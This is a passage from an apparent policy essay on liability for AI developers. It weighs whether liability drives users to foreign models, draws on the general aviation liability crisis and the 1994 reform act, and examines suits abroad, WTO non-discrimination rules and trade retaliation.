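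Those rules are weak evidence about liability because they concern competition and privacy, and a developer has to spend money complying with them even if it never harms anyone. The fines also depend on a company's presence in Europe, not only its nationality. The big American platforms have European subsidiaries that regulators can reach, while Clearview, also American, has no European office and has not paid its fines. Ireland fined TikTok, which has a Chinese parent and an Irish subsidiary, €530 million in 2025. ITIF itself reports that Chinese models made their largest gains in developing countries, where European rules are unlikely to have been the cause.

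Harm may still fall even if some customers leave. Suppose American models cause 100 units of harm a year, and liability makes them 20% safer. If a tenth of their use moves to foreign models that are twice as dangerous as the American ones were before liability, the American models cause 72 units and the foreign ones 20, for a total of 92. Harm would rise above 100 only if more than a sixth of use moved. If the foreign models were no more dangerous than the American ones were before liability, switching could cancel the improvement only if all use moved.

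### Small aircraft before and after 1994

Small aircraft offer a rough test of the objection, because American manufacturers blamed lawsuits for their decline and Congress then limited those lawsuits. According to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, American shipments of private and business aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. The industry's spending on claims and legal defense rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. In 1987 the three main manufacturers of single-engine planes put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 per aircraft. A new single-engine plane cost nearly $112,000 on average in 1990.

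Abungu and co-authors write that they have never heard of a company that stopped a business because of strict liability. Cessna may be an example. It stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986, and its chief executive later called unlimited exposure to lawsuits the only reason. Rodriguez reports that Cessna still spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits over the next eight years, and that at least one concerned a 47-year-old plane. Cessna would have faced suits over its old planes anyway, so only the prospect of suits over new planes gave it a reason to stop.

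GAO found that many of its customers bought used planes or built their own from kits instead of turning to foreign manufacturers. From 1989 to 1992, more new single-engine registrations were for kit planes than for planes from traditional manufacturers. Someone who builds a plane from a kit takes over part of the manufacturer's work, and with it some of the responsibility, much as a company does when it fine-tunes a downloaded model. Copies of older AI models are like the used planes, since they remain available after a developer stops publishing new ones.

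Foreign manufacturers did make some gains. Rodriguez reports that the industry's trade balance fell from a $340 million surplus in 1978 to an $800 million deficit in 1992. In *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment* (Peterman, 1994), an industry engineer says that American manufacturers had exported at least 30% of their aircraft and lost this trade as production collapsed. According to *A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* (2008), supporters of reform also complained that European rivals had time limits on their liability, commonly ten years.

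Liability probably did not cause most of this. Nearly half of the change in the trade balance had happened by 1981, when liability costs were still climbing. A European manufacturer sued over a crash in Ohio could not normally rely on its own country's time limit either. Its advantage was probably that it had fewer old planes flying in the United States. The United States also stayed strong in business jets, whose manufacturers faced the same courts but could spread the cost over a much higher price.

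Other things were hurting sales too. Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, warn against blaming lawsuits alone and point to interest rates, among other causes. The experts GAO consulted added recessions, the repeal of a tax credit, fuel prices and a declining interest in flying.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against American and foreign manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production in 1996, and American shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. This is fair evidence that liability had discouraged production, although the economy was also booming, shipments were still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure, and prices kept rising. American manufacturers made 67% of the world's general aviation shipments in 2011, according to the International Trade Administration's *General Aviation* (2012), but that figure doesn't show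 whether they won back sales from foreign rivals because of the reform.

AI developers should worry most about the years of claims that one product can generate. A developer that publishes weights could face lawsuits over old copies long after it stops earning money from the model. A new rival, whether foreign or American, would have no old models to be sued over. A time limit on claims would therefore help established developers of any nationality, but it would stop some people harmed by old models from suing.

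### Suing at home for harm abroad

Liability clearly disadvantages domestic developers when their own courts compensate people harmed in other countries. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer both sell a medical chatbot in Brazil, and each chatbot seriously injures one user in 100,000 a year. An American court would award $1 million for each injury, and a Brazilian court $200,000. If Brazilian patients can sue the American developer in California, its expected liability is $10 per user a year. They can't sue the Chinese developer there, because it is not based in the United States and the injury has nothing to do with its American business, so its expected liability is at most $2.

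The $8 difference works like a tax that only the American developer pays. Sykes (2008), in *Transnational Forum Shopping as a Trade and Investment Issue*, compares such differences to discriminatory tariffs and argues that they can make the world as a whole poorer. A possible remedy is to limit foreign victims to the courts and law of the place where they were harmed, though Sykes does not think this is efficient in every case. If Brazilian courts were too slow or weak, for instance, a suit in California might be the only way to make developers careful.

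American courts can already dismiss a case in favor of a foreign court, or keep it and apply foreign law. After a Piper plane crashed in Scotland in 1976, killing six Scots, their representative sued in the United States because its law was more favorable. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court let the trial judge dismiss the case so that it could be heard in Scotland. In another case, a Missouri family sued General Motors over a crash in Mexico, and a federal appeals court upheld the use of Mexican law.

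Judges have some discretion in these decisions, but an AI liability statute could remove the doubt by covering only harm suffered in the United States. American developers would still be more exposed than Chinese developers to judgments from other countries, because a Brazilian who wins a lawsuit in Brazil has a better chance of collecting in California than in Hangzhou.

### Equal treatment and retaliation

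Trade law limits how far a government can offset a foreign developer's advantage by giving it stricter rules. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must treat one another's goods no worse than their own, and they have made a similar promise for the services they chose to list. The United States listed computer services, which probably include online chatbots.

China could complain that stand-in liability breaks this promise, because American courts can nearly always reach American developers and the rule would in practice apply only to foreign ones. The United States could reply that the rule depends on whether victims can collect, not on nationality. It could also point to the WTO's services agreement, which doesn't require countries to make up for disadvantages inherent in being foreign.

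Two older disputes suggest how a trade panel might rule. In 1989 a panel found that the United States had discriminated by sending patent complaints about imports through a separate procedure that was harder on defendants. But it accepted that orders stopping goods at the border could sometimes be justified, because court orders against foreign manufacturers are hard to enforce. In 2005 Antigua won a case against American bans on online gambling. The United States had a good reason for the bans but could not show that it applied them equally to domestic betting on horse races.

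An insurance requirement would therefore be easier to defend if it applied to every developer above a certain size and let foreign ones meet it with a bank guarantee. A rule that named Chinese developers would need a different justification, probably national security.

These limits are hard to enforce because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Retaliation may be a stronger deterrent. In July 2026 Semafor reported that the United States was threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies and that China was promising to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so China would probably have to retaliate against other American companies, such as those that manufacture there.

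American developers have much more to lose in Europe and India. Governments already target one another's technology companies in trade disputes. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies over the EU's treatment of American technology firms, and named the French developer Mistral among them.

Other countries could also copy an American rule. If India made its hospitals liable for harm caused by any developer without Indian assets, large American developers could set up a subsidiary there or provide a guarantee. A small Ohio company that sells a medical chatbot might be unable to afford either, and Indian hospitals would have good reason to stop using the chatbot.
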